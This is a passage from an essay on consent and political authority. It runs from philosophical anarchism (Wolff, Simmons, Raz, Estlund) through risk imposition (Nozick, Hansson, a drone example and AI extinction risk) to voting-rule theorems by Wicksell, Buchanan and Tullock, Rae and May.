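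He nevertheless rejects drawing lots as a way to settle disagreements. He accepts chance when a walker lost in a forest can't tell which path is better, or when an army needs only half the available men and can't divide the burden equally. In those cases, no one can control the obstacle. He argues that disagreement is, at least in theory, within people's control, so rational people of good will must have some way to resolve it without giving up their autonomy. He never says what that way is. Someone who expects reasonable people to go on disagreeing has little reason to accept his distinction.

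### Rousseau and the outvoted

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a citizen remains free even when she loses a vote. On his account, the assembly asks its members whether a proposal fits the *general will*, which every citizen shares and which aims at the common good, rather than which law they prefer. A citizen who loses has therefore misjudged what she wanted, and if her side had won, she would have got something she did not want.

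Wolff thinks this argument is less sinister than it sounds. He imagines a man who asks a railway conductor for the Boston train, mishears the answer and runs towards the Philadelphia train. A conductor who pushes him onto the right train makes him do what he wants. Similarly, a junior doctor mistakes appendicitis for poisoning and orders a stomach pump that would kill the patient. A senior colleague who cancels the order helps the junior doctor do what he wanted, which was to cure the patient.

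In both stories the person who intervenes knows better, so Rousseau's argument works only if the majority is always right about the common good. Wolff sees no reason to believe that. He suggests that Rousseau confused an assembly that aims at the common good with one that achieves it. He also suspects that Rousseau confused two questions voters might be answering. If they are predicting which side will win, the majority is right by definition, but if they are judging which law is best, it may be wrong. If majorities were usually right, the losers would have a reason to doubt their own view, but losing a vote would still not be consent.

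### A right not to be bound

Simmons and Green start from a right instead of a duty. Like Locke, they hold that nobody has to obey a state without having consented. Because this is a right, a person may give it up. Someone who freely swears to obey a decent state is therefore bound by the oath and has done nothing wrong by swearing it.

Simmons is a different kind of anarchist from Wolff. He accepts that a legitimate state is possible, for example an ideally free and just democracy founded on a real contract, and argues only that existing states are not legitimate. Green likewise holds that only consent could justify the authority states claim, and denies that people have a general duty to obey the law. But in *The Authority of the State* he rejects philosophical anarchism and defends civility, a willingness to tolerate some imperfection in institutions.

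Simmons also considers whether a state's good qualities could replace consent. He argues that if citizens must support their government because it is just, then an American must support just institutions in Sweden as much as those at home. Justice alone therefore doesn't explain why people owe special obedience to their own country.

Philosophical anarchism does not permit people to ignore the law. Just laws often require what people ought to do anyway, and drunk driving, for example, would be wrong even if no law forbade it. Simmons distinguishes philosophical anarchists from political anarchists, who want to oppose all states and destroy them if possible. Philosophical anarchists decide case by case how to respond to the state, without presuming that they should obey. Wolff compares this to his holidays in Britain, where he obeys the law out of self-interest and respect for public order,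 without believing that he owes the British government obedience.

Philosophical anarchism is weaker than a requirement that actions have the consent of everyone they affect. On this view, people who haven't consented have no duty to obey a government just because it is the government, but officials may still do whatever would be justified without special authority. Police officers may stop a murderer without his consent, for example, as any bystander may. But officials can't settle an objection just by saying that the law has been passed.

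Some philosophers have responded by redefining authority so that it has little or no connection with a duty to obey, as Dagger describes in *Authority, Legitimacy, and the Obligation to Obey the Law*. In the weakest version discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, authority is only morally justified coercion, such as an army might use while occupying a country in a just war. Simmons objects that a zookeeper might have that sort of right over animals, whereas states claim their subjects' obedience and even loyalty. Redefining authority in this way concedes the anarchists' main point, that states have no general claim to obedience.

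### Raz's service account

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that authority is justified by the service it provides. Under his "normal justification thesis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, person A usually has authority over person B if B would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by treating A's directives as binding than by judging for herself. For example, people already have reason to contribute fairly to the common good, but can't easily work out alone how much to pay or to whom. A tax authority can settle this for them.

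Suppose a nurse who calculates every dose herself gets 95 in 100 right, while the hospital's chart gets 99 right. If she overrides the chart whenever her answer differs from it, she will still get only 95 right. She does better by following the chart every time, even though it is wrong once in 100 times, because she can't tell in advance when that will be. Heidi Hurd and others object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz answers that people may depart from a directive when it is clearly mistaken, and that they can spot clear mistakes without thinking through every case from scratch.

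This is a strong reply to Wolff, because it shows that people who insist on their own judgement can act worse as a result. It is a much weaker reply to Simmons. The chart would have no authority over a pharmacologist whose own judgement is more reliable than the chart, and similarly a law may bind one citizen but not another. Raz accepts this and denies that the subjects of any existing state have a general duty to obey its laws.

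His account also leaves out what people think of being governed. If good results were all that mattered, a wise stranger might acquire authority over an adult who had considered the stranger's advice and refused it. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it is perverse to make a state's authority completely independent of its subjects' considered opinions. Egoumenides (2014), in *Philosophical Anarchism and Political Obligation*, notes that Raz himself thinks a complete justification of authority must do more than give valid reasons for accepting it.

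### Law as a settlement of what justice requires

Simmons compares the state to Amnesty International. A person may have good reason to support Amnesty's work, but Amnesty can't demand membership fees from her unless she joins, and she may prefer to help through another organisation. He argues that a duty to promote justice likewise doesn't require anyone to obey a particular state.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the comparison overlooks how laws give people a common set of rules. The same principles of justice can support many systems of property and contract, and people can treat each other justly only if they follow the same one. Someone who ignores her neighbours' property rights doesn't make up for it by sending money to protect property abroad. This reply also weakens Simmons's point about Sweden, because the rules in force where a person lives settle what she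 owes her neighbours.

An anarchist could reply with Wolff's example of a sinking ship. A passenger follows the captain's orders because everybody else does, and would follow anyone else's orders if the other passengers did. Similarly, people may have to respect property rules because their neighbours rely on them, whether the rules came from a parliament, a custom or a usurper. That duty would come from the shared practice and would not give the lawmaker a right to be obeyed.

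The reply also covers only laws that people need to follow together. Simmons points out that the state's task may be essential even if not every act of compliance is. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road protects nobody. Defenders answer that if everyone decides for themselves when a law matters, nobody can rely on others to follow it. This is a good reason to obey when others are relying on the law, but Simmons's case-by-case judgement can take that into account.

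### The air crash

A philosopher who wants to keep consent at the centre of political authority might instead question the power to refuse. Consent given under duress has no effect, and many philosophers think that nobody can validly consent to slavery. But in consent theory a refusal is always effective, however bad the reasons for it. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, asks why refusals shouldn't have to meet standards too. This question motivates his theory of normative consent, on which some wrongful refusals are void.

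In Estlund's example of a plane crash, a passenger named Joe refuses to help. On ordinary consent theory, he escapes the flight attendant's authority because, "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund says that unless the stakes are especially high, Joe should fetch bandages when she tells him to, even if he correctly thinks that fresh water should come first, because she is in charge. She also doesn't have to ask for his agreement first. If his refusal would have made no difference, he can't escape her authority by pointing out that he never had the chance to refuse.

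Estlund applies the same reasoning to a state that collects taxes for national defence and sometimes divides the burden unfairly by mistake. If the state is making a competent effort to be fair, refusing its authority might be wrong, and citizens would then have to pay even when their bill is somewhat too high.

This works for states only if ordinary citizens are in Joe's position. He faces a single emergency, with one person able to organise the rescue, whereas a citizen faces thousands of laws, many of them far from urgent. According to Estlund, Simmons would allow authority without consent if accepting it were necessary to fulfil a moral duty, but doubts that this ever happens. Edmundson (2011) argues that theories of political obligation rely on the power consent has in everyday dealings, and that normative consent has too few of consent's virtues to justify a duty to obey.

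Estlund admits that many wrongful refusals still count. A person may be wrong to refuse sex in a committed relationship, or to refuse to lend a car to a friend who has often lent theirs, but nobody may touch the person or take the car anyway. However, Estlund thinks that if someone never lets a roommate play the stereo, the roommate may eventually ignore the refusal. He has no general rule for telling these cases apart. He suggests that refusing authority may differ from refusing sex or the car because, when a refusal of authority is void, this creates only a duty to obey and gives nobody permission to interfere with anyone's body or property.

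This limits how far normative consent can satisfy a consent constraint. Even if a citizen has a duty to pay her taxes, seizing the money would need a further justification. If the office worker's colleagues would be wrong to object to her plan, that alone doesn't allow anyone to delete their files.

### Equal respect for people who disagree

The democratic reply accepts that people will go on disagreeing about justice. Citizens have to share one legal system, and nobody can get exactly the laws they want unless others yield. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the fair solution as giving everyone an equal vote and a real chance to take part in the discussion. Those who lose must then accept the result, within limits, even if they think it unjust. Peter Singer argues that someone who refuses puts herself in the position of a dictator, because she gives her own opinion more weight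 than everyone else's combined.

An outvoted citizen may ask why she should put equal respect above her own principle of justice. Thomas Christiano answers that justice must be public, so that reasonably conscientious people can see that the state is treating them as equals. They can see this in an equal vote, but not in a policy based on a principle they reject. The encyclopedia's entry says that critics may still ask why it should matter more for justice to be visible than for it to be correct.

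This is the most convincing reply where a group must have a single arrangement, such as one side of the road to drive on. It gives the outvoted a duty to accept a decision because of how the group made it, and anarchists deny that there are content-independent duties of this kind. The charge of dictatorship is weaker against someone who only wants to be left alone, such as a hermit who refuses to join a pension scheme, because she isn't trying to decide anything for the others. Permanent minorities also have a complaint, because they may lose every vote, while Wolff's lottery would give them some chance of winning. Equal respect therefore doesn't clearly favour majority rule over every alternative.

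The argument also applies only to people who had a vote. If a country decides democratically to build a dam that floods a valley across the border, its citizens may owe it to each other to accept the result. The people in the valley had no vote, so they don't deny anyone an equal say by refusing to accept the result.

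## Arguments about risks imposed on people who were not asked

The people in the flooded valley know that the dam will affect them, and how. Most actions affect strangers less directly, by slightly raising their risk of harm. A woman who drives across town makes each pedestrian there slightly more likely to die that day. She hasn't asked them and couldn't, because she doesn't know who will be out walking.

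If people had a right not to be exposed to any chance of being killed, a driver's neighbours could stop her from using her car. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that she could also veto their coal fires, because the smoke harms her health. He calls the result "a society of stalemates". Under this rule everyone could block almost anything that anyone else does, whereas the office worker's colleagues could block one plan.

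### Nozick on crossing a boundary

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) describes a person's rights as a line around her, which others may cross if she consents. Nozick asks whether crossings without consent should all be forbidden, or allowed as long as the person responsible pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the crossing had never happened.

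Nozick thinks compensation alone would be unfair. Suppose a film crew would pay up to $500 to use a garden, and the owner would accept anything from $100. If they bargained, they would settle on a price in between. If the crew may use the garden without asking and pay full compensation, the owner gets only $100 and the crew keeps the whole gain.

Nozick's more interesting objection is about fear. Someone who hears that a man slipped, broke his arm and won $2,000 in damages may think he was lucky. But if a stranger tells her that he may break her arm next month, and will pay her $2,000 if he does, she will spend the month afraid. The stranger could pay her for the fear as well, but if such attacks were allowed, many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick concludes that society may forbid acts that people would fear even if they were sure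 of compensation. Borrowing someone's car without asking is different, because few people would fear it if they knew they would be fully repaid.

Forbidding every other crossing would go too far. Sometimes nobody can reach the victim in time, or identify the victim beforehand without surveying the whole population, which might cost more than the act is worth. Nozick would allow some such crossings if compensation followed, but he admits he has no precise principle for deciding which.

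Probability makes the problem harder. A single risky act may be so unlikely to hurt a given person that it doesn't frighten her, while thousands of such acts together give her good reason to be afraid. Banning all of them would be needlessly strict, since a smaller number would do no harm. Nozick notes that trains and mines may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette with enough empty chambers. A society can ban the game and still allow trains and mines because they are useful, but some central body has to make that decision.

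One might instead say that an act violates someone's rights once its *expected harm*, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches a fixed amount. But the natural-rights tradition in which Nozick works holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of death has an expected harm of

0.000000001 × $10,000,000 = $0.01,

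or one penny. A limit low enough to protect the penny would therefore forbid a risk that hardly anyone worries about, while a higher limit would permit petty theft.

Nozick is left with three ways society can treat a risky act: forbid it, permit it if the person responsible pays anyone who gets hurt, or permit it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Forbidding the act also burdens the person who wants to do it. A driver with epilepsy, for example, might never hurt anybody, but a ban would leave him paying for taxis for the rest of his life. Paying everyone exposed would be fairer, but working out all the payments would be enormously cumbersome.

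The legal scholar Charles Fried proposed a simpler arrangement, in which people let each other impose "normal" risks of death in exchange for the right to do the same. Nozick objects that a child who dies in a road accident never received the benefits the driver did. The child who died does not benefit from other children growing up to drive.

### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Several writers have tried to extend informed consent from medicine to engineering and land use. Hansson gives three reasons why this doesn't work. First, planners can't identify the affected people precisely enough to know whom to ask. Second, informed consent gives each person a veto, which is unrealistic for a large project. Third, consent comes too late, because the public can only accept or refuse a finished proposal, when people should also help develop the alternatives. Even if planners could find everyone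 and everyone said yes, residents might have agreed to an incinerator only because nobody had offered them a recycling plant.

Hansson thinks informed consent may still work between a company and its individual customers or employees. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (2016), Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn examine this possibility for engineered nanomaterials, whose health effects are uncertain. They argue that valid consent depends partly on the relationship between the two sides. A worker who depends on an employer may not be free to refuse, and a shopper may learn little from a distant manufacturer.

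The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that consent to an action doesn't automatically extend to its consequences. A patient may agree to a genetic test without agreeing to receive bad news. By the same reasoning, a resident who freely agrees to a new road hasn't agreed to be hit by a lorry on it.

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, and asks what could override it. He argues that a larger total benefit isn't enough. In one of his examples, a repairman can fix a gas leak at a chemical factory, but doing so gives him a 0.9 chance of dying. Releasing the gas instead would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 chance of dying. That is ten expected deaths rather than 0.9, so adding up expected deaths favours sending in the repairman. Hansson argues that a rational person might still refuse to treat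 the repairman so unfairly.

Requiring that each risk benefit the person exposed to it would be too strict, since most people gain nothing from a stranger's car journey. But drivers can exchange risks, each accepting the danger from other cars in return for permission to drive. Exchanges can also be indirect. A woman may live beside a factory whose products she never uses, and buy goods from another factory whose neighbours use the first factory's products. Hansson also requires these exchanges to be fair, because otherwise one class of workers could do all the dangerous jobs for a tiny share of the benefits. His final rule allows someone to be exposed to a risk only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

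This explains why the woman may drive across town. But it replaces consent with fairness, as some of the defences of residence do. A neighbour who thinks the system is unfair can argue against it, but she can't refuse to take part.

### The paralysis argument

The philosophers William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, consider harms much further in the future. Their argument has five steps:

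1. Driving to a shop slightly delays other people, some of whom may conceive a child that day. A few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and therefore who is born.
2. The new person affects other people's lives, including when they conceive children, so the effects spread. American drivers have three or four accidents each in a lifetime, and about three accidents in 1,000 are fatal. Over time, a trip to buy milk can be expected to cause many deaths and to prevent about as many.
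3. According to most moral theories that put constraints on harming people, doing harm is worse than allowing it, and the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for giving someone an equal benefit.
4. The deaths the trip causes therefore outweigh the deaths it prevents, and the milk is far too small a benefit to make up the difference.
5. Someone who sits still merely allows things to happen, so everyone should do as little as possible.

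Suppose that causing a death counts ten times as much as preventing one. If the trip causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, its balance is 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the driver to someone offered a dollar to roll a pair of enchanted dice, which will save a life if the total is low and kill someone if it is high. Most people who believe in constraints on harming would refuse to roll.

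They regard the conclusion as absurd and offer it as a reason to doubt the constraints in step 3. Their argument is about harm, but asking for consent wouldn't avoid the problem, because nobody can tell who will be in the accidents and many of the victims haven't been born.

James Lenman suggests avoiding this problem by ignoring effects that nobody could foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that those effects are hard to identify. Suppose a button has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. Someone who learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people should reconsider. The probability below which an effect can be ignored must therefore depend on how bad the effect would be, so vast later effects may still count.

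Another reply is that the deaths come about through other people's free choices. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator shares responsibility for the killings, even though others pull the triggers.

It is also unclear whether staying still avoids doing harm. Staying at home changes the traffic too, and so helps determine who will be born. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that even if the whole course of history depends on someone staying still, it doesn't follow that each death in it does. They admit they aren't completely confident that their argument favours staying still. This seems a serious weakness, since the argument needs some option that does less harm than ordinary life.

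Another response appeals to people's prospects at the time of the act. For any stranger, the trip to the shop is as likely to save her life as to end it. The driver can expect to benefit and nobody else's prospects get worse, so the driver could justify the trip to everyone in advance. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm. A community considers buying an ambulance that will run over a pedestrian if stopping would cost the lives of a greater number of patients on board. If everyone is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, the ambulance may improve everyone's chances of survival, but MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to buy it.

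That judgement is plausible, but the ambulance is designed to run over a particular person to save others, whereas nobody plans the accidents that result from a trip to the shop. Someone who wants to keep the constraints could consistently hold that good prospects can justify accidental harm but not planned killing, and this looks like their best reply.

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another answer, which is that people could escape paralysis by devoting their lives to improving the very long-term future, for example by working to prevent human extinction. Such work aims at benefits as vast as the harms it might cause, though devoting one's life to it would be extremely demanding.

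### A test case with drones

Suppose a hospital wants to send defibrillators by drone to people having heart attacks in a town of 100,000. For most residents, the yearly chance of being killed by a falling drone would be one in a million, and the chance of being saved would be three in a million. The 500 people who live beside the launch pad would face a yearly risk of eight in a million because every flight would pass over them, and they would gain nothing because ambulances already reach them quickly. Over ten years, the drones would kill about one person and save about three.

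The town could set a *threshold* and ignore risks below it. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for lethal risks are one in 100,000 and one in a million. At a yearly limit of one in 100,000, the hospital may fly its drones, even over the people beside the pad. At one in a million it may not fly over them, and if there is no other route, about three people die who could have been saved. Under the looser limit, 20 operators that each add a risk of one in a million would all pass, but together they would expose an ordinary resident to twice the limit.

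The hospital could instead pay *compensation*. At $10 for each one-in-a-million risk, it would owe

(99,500 × $10) + (500 × $80) = $1,035,000

a year. Paying $10 million to the family of each person killed would cost the same on average, but the person who died would get nothing. Paying everyone exposed at least gives her some money while she is alive. But the hospital chose the price. A resident who wanted $1,000, or who wouldn't agree for any amount, still gets $10, while asking residents to name their own price would encourage some to hold out for more.

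The third repair requires an *expected benefit to each person*. The drones meet this requirement for most residents, whose yearly chance of survival they improve by two in a million, but not for the 500 people beside the pad. The hospital could move the pad, or pay those people enough to make the scheme worth it for them. This is the most convincing of the three repairs, because it doesn't let a gain to one person cancel a loss to another. But it still relies on the hospital's view of what benefits people. A resident who has signed an order refusing resuscitation can't gain from a defibrillator, and the hospital may not find that out unless it asks her.

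Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) recommends asking who bears a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision. Most townspeople bear the risk and also benefit, while the people beside the pad only bear the risk. None of them have a say under any of the repairs, and neither do visitors in town that day. The hospital may owe an objector money or a safer flight path, but her refusal doesn't stop the drones. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial puts bystanders at risk, such as the relatives of someone given a live vaccine.

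### Risking everyone's life with AI

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström, writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, complains that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives were at stake.

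A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths, though Häggström is wary of relying on such calculations when probabilities are tiny. He thinks the current risk from AI development is well above 10 per cent, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

Häggström argues for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. He doesn't want to give each person a veto, because that would halt technological progress. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders says that developers shouldn't impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and that people without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision.

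The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more willing to accept the risk. According to Häggström, Aaronson would not halt AI development if its chance of causing human extinction were below 2 per cent, a limit he calls his "Faust parameter". Aaronson argues that AI might save humanity from many other dangers it faces. If those dangers had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and AI cut this to 5 per cent while adding a 2 per cent risk of its own, everyone's chance of survival would improve. A halt would then itself endanger people who hadn't agreed to it.

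This is a serious argument, but nobody has reliable figures to put into it. Aaronson also treats the parameter as a matter of individual judgement. That works for a passenger deciding whether to risk her own life, but an AI release would expose people who accept a 2 per cent risk and people who accept only one in a million to the same danger. Häggström adds that the risks accumulate if companies apply the limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing extinction, the chance of survival would be

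0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49.

A fair exchange of risks is harder to arrange for AI than for driving. Drivers endanger each other, but most people couldn't impose a comparable risk on an AI company. Nobody could be compensated after a catastrophe that killed everyone. An election would give some of the people at risk a say, but the losing side would still face a danger it had voted against. Even if every person in the United States voted, about 96 per cent of the people Häggström considers to be in danger would have no vote.

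## Theorems on unanimity and majority rule

Economists and political scientists have tried to prove how many people should have to agree before a group acts. Most of their proofs compare having to accept a change one opposes with missing a change one wants.

### Wicksell's taxpayers

The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell argued in 1896 that public spending should need almost everyone's approval. He called it "a blatant injustice" to make someone pay for an activity that doesn't further his interests (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). If each taxpayer must approve both the spending and his own share of the bill, he will agree only when he thinks the benefit is worth what he pays. Wicksell wrote that nobody can then complain (quoted in *The Wicksellian Unanimity Rule*, 2006).

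Such a rule can pass projects that a majority would reject. Suppose five households consider a street lamp that costs $100. It is worth $50, $30, $18, $15 and $7 to them, or $120 in all. If each must pay $20, three of the five lose money and vote against it. If they instead pay $42, $25, $15, $12 and $6, every household gains and all five can agree. But each household has a reason to understate the lamp's value to it, so that the others will pay more.

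Because of this bargaining, Wicksell settled for less than unanimity. According to the encyclopedia entry *Wicksell, Knut*, he suggested a majority of three quarters or seven eighths, since requiring everyone's agreement would make collective projects too hard to arrange. With 1,000 taxpayers, a seven-eighths rule lets 875 of them tax the other 125. Wicksell also thought the rule was fair only if the existing distribution of property was just. Otherwise, a man living on a stolen estate could veto the tax that would return it.

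### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock turned Wicksell's compromise into a general theory in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which proposals will come up or which side she will be on. She expects two kinds of cost.

*External costs* are what she loses through other people's decisions. If any one resident could order repairs to his own street at the town's expense, he would get the whole benefit while paying only a fraction of the bill, and the town would repair far too many streets. Each additional signature the rule requires stops some of these projects. If everybody must sign, her external costs are zero, because she can refuse anything that would harm her.

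*Decision costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first as the required number of supporters grows, because a group that needs only a few can replace anyone who asks too much. When nearly everyone must agree, the group can't replace anyone, so everyone has a reason to hold out. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock point to towns where the owners of 20 per cent of the nearby property can block a change in land use. Winning over the owners of 80 per cent is much easier than winning over every owner.

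As the number of people who must agree rises, external costs fall, reaching zero when everyone must agree, while decision costs rise ever more steeply. The sum of the two falls and then rises, and the best rule is at its lowest point. For example, suppose that when *k* members of a ten-person club must agree, each member expects external costs of 2(10 − *k*)² dollars and decision costs of (*k* − 1)² dollars. The total is lowest, at 54 dollars, when seven members must agree.

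| Members who must agree | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $162 | $0 | $162 |
| 4 | $72 | $9 | $81 |
| 6 | $32 | $25 | $57 |
| 7 | $18 | $36 | $54 |
| 8 | $8 | $49 | $57 |
| 10 | $0 | $81 | $81 |

This club should require seven votes. If being overruled cost three times as much, the best number would be nine, which fits Buchanan and Tullock's view that people will want something close to unanimity where their property rights are at stake. If deciding cost three times as much instead, the best number would be five, which is not a majority. Buchanan and Tullock accept this, and see little reason to prefer 51 per cent to 49. If leaving members to act separately would cost each of them only $50, the club would do better to do that than to decide together, even under the seven-vote rule.

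Dennis Mueller has defended half the votes as a special threshold for passing a measure. If 40 votes out of 100 are enough, 43 people can pass a measure and another 45 can then repeal it. But Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2013), in *The Value of Formalism*, point out that a group can prevent this by making the first decision final. For example, four of the nine US Supreme Court justices can agree to hear a case, and the other five can't undo that decision.

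The bowl shape is an assumption. External costs might stay high until nearly everyone has to agree, and voters might become easier to persuade as support grows. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (Nguyen 2024) shows that the total cost can then be highest at intermediate majorities, so that the best choice is either unanimity or no collective action. *On the Optimal Majority Rule* models a committee that considers random proposals until one gets enough votes, which avoids having to assume the cost curves. Unanimity makes the committee wait too long, while a low threshold makes it accept poor proposals. The best share of votes to require equals the chance that a given member gets more than the average benefit from a proposal.

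In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock say that if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity. They depart from it only to reduce these "decision costs", and they assume that everyone has agreed to the constitution that allows less than unanimity. As with Locke's founders, consent to a procedure then stands in for consent to each decision. But Buchanan and Tullock show only that a self-interested person who didn't know her future position would accept such a constitution, not that anyone has accepted one. They also admit that their analysis has little relevance to a society divided into fixed groups, one of which already dominates, because people in that society know which side they will be on.

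### How often each person loses

The political scientist Douglas Rae ignored bargaining and counted how often a person would be on the losing side, either because a proposal she opposes passes or because one she supports fails. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved Rae's result that simple majority rule makes this least likely. Under majority rule the smaller side always loses, while under any other rule the larger side sometimes does. Someone who is equally likely to be any member of the group therefore loses least often under majority rule.

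If five people vote on a proposal by majority rule, and each supports it with probability one half, independently of the others, then each person is on the losing side about 31 per cent of the time. A supporter loses if at most one of the other four supports the proposal, and an opponent loses if at least three of the other four support it. Both probabilities are 5/16.

Under unanimity, an opponent never loses. A supporter wins only if all four of the others agree, so she loses with probability 15/16. Since each person is a supporter half the time, the overall chance of losing is

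½ × 15/16 + ½ × 0 = 15/32,

or about 47 per cent.

This counts a blocked change as exactly as bad as an unwanted one. A defender of consent will disagree. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs her far more than one who declines to perform an operation she would like. If an unwanted change is *w* times as bad as a blocked one, the expected losses become

- majority rule: (5 + 5*w*)/32
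- four votes out of five: (11 + *w*)/32
- unanimity: 15/32.

Majority rule is best if *w* is below 1.5, four votes out of five if it is between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity if it is above 4. The theorem gives no reason to choose one value of *w* over another, so it can't show that a consent constraint is mistaken.

It does show how much weight such a constraint must give to an unwanted change in a large group. About 990 colleagues support the office worker's plan and ten oppose it, so blocking the plan would be justified only if overruling one colleague were roughly 99 times as bad as denying another what they want.

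Rae's count also leaves out how much people care. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* addresses this in part, for large elections in which voting is voluntary and takes time or effort. Suppose 90 per cent of the population prefers option A, but the other 10 per cent cares at least nine times as much about getting B. The minority then turns out at a rate at least nine times as high, and B wins. In this model, majority rule is the only one of the simple and supermajority rules that reliably picks the option with the greater total benefit, but the losing side still hasn't consented to the result.

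### When unanimity fails by its own standard

For constitutional decisions, Buchanan and Tullock would allow only changes that benefit someone and harm nobody, which economists call *Pareto improvements*. In *The Pareto Efficiency and Expected Costs of k-Majority Rules* (2004), Keith Dougherty and Julian Edward identify conditions under which unanimity is less likely than other rules to choose the option this standard favours, even though anyone whom a change would harm can veto it.

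This can happen when voters make mistakes, as Dougherty and colleagues show in their later simulations. For example, suppose a change would benefit all 100 people at a town meeting, but each has a 3 per cent chance of misjudging it and voting no. Under unanimity, it passes with probability

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

A rule requiring 90 votes would pass it almost every time. But that rule would usually also pass a change that helps 95 people and ruins five, which unanimity would almost always stop. Which rule does better therefore depends on how often each kind of proposal comes up and how well people judge their own interests.

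Dougherty and Edward also prove that, under fairly weak conditions, the difference can be negligible in a large group. If each of 100 people is equally likely to gain or lose from a proposal, it will get at least 70 votes only about once in 25,000 attempts. A 70-vote rule then blocks harmful proposals almost as reliably as unanimity. This is less reassuring when people's interests are correlated, because 80 homeowners might outvote 20 tenants every time.

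A higher threshold can increase the harm. In one of the 2013 simulations, each new version of a proposal is worse for 50 of the 100 voters and better for the rest. Under rules requiring fewer than 40 votes, the first version usually passes. Raising the threshold from 40 towards 50 delays the decision until a more damaging version passes, and above 50 no version passes.

Economists also ask whether a rule leads to a *Pareto-optimal* outcome, one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto* (Dougherty and Edward, 2005) finds that majority rule is almost always better than unanimity at selecting such outcomes if proposals are random, and a laboratory test by Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014) supports this finding. But a Pareto-optimal outcome is little evidence of consent. A theft can end in one, since the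 victim can't get the money back without making the thief worse off.

### May's theorem

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four conditions. It treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts extra support for an option against that option, and lets one voter break a tie by changing sides.

Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, state the theorem formally. Each of *n* people votes for option 1, written *v*ᵢ = 1, or for option −1, written *v*ᵢ = −1. The rule *f* takes the whole list of votes *v* and gives 1 or −1 for the winning option, or 0 for a tie. It must meet five conditions:

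1. *Universal domain*: *f* gives a result for every possible list of votes.
2. *Anonymity*: rearranging the same votes among different people doesn't change the result.
3. *Symmetry*: *f*(−*v*) = −*f*(*v*), so if everyone switches sides, the result switches too.
4. *Monotonicity*: if nobody's vote is lower in *v* than in *w*, then *f*(*v*) ≥ *f*(*w*).
5. *Positive responsiveness*: if *f*(*w*) = 0, and *v* differs from *w* only because one or more people have moved from −1 to 1, then *f*(*v*) = 1.

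A rule meets all five conditions if and only if it picks option 1 when the sum of the votes is positive, picks option −1 when the sum is negative, and gives a tie when the sum is zero.

The proof is short for ten voters. Anonymity means that only the totals matter. If the vote is five to five and everyone switches sides, the totals stay the same, so the result must too. Symmetry also requires the result to reverse, and a tie is the only result that stays the same when reversed. One person changing sides then breaks the tie, so six votes beat four. Monotonicity means that larger majorities win too.

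A consent constraint violates symmetry, the requirement that the group treat both options equally. When an existing arrangement stays in place unless everyone agrees to change it, one vote to keep it defeats 999 votes to change it. May's theorem assumes symmetry, so it doesn't show that this is wrong. Goodin and List note that criminal trials deliberately favour acquittal, whereas civil trials hold both sides to the same standard. Dropping symmetry can also strengthen the formal case for unanimity. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* shows that, when some other conditions replace symmetry, a unanimity rule that ranks the options in a fixed order of precedence is robust, which roughly means that no other rule works properly for a wider range of voters' preferences.

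A group might instead try to protect minorities without favouring either option. Goodin and List prove that no rule can simultaneously give a minority a veto, treat the two options alike and choose a winner whenever one option has more votes. For example, if a group required two thirds of the votes to adopt either option, a vote of 60 to 40 would adopt neither.

### A veto for everyone

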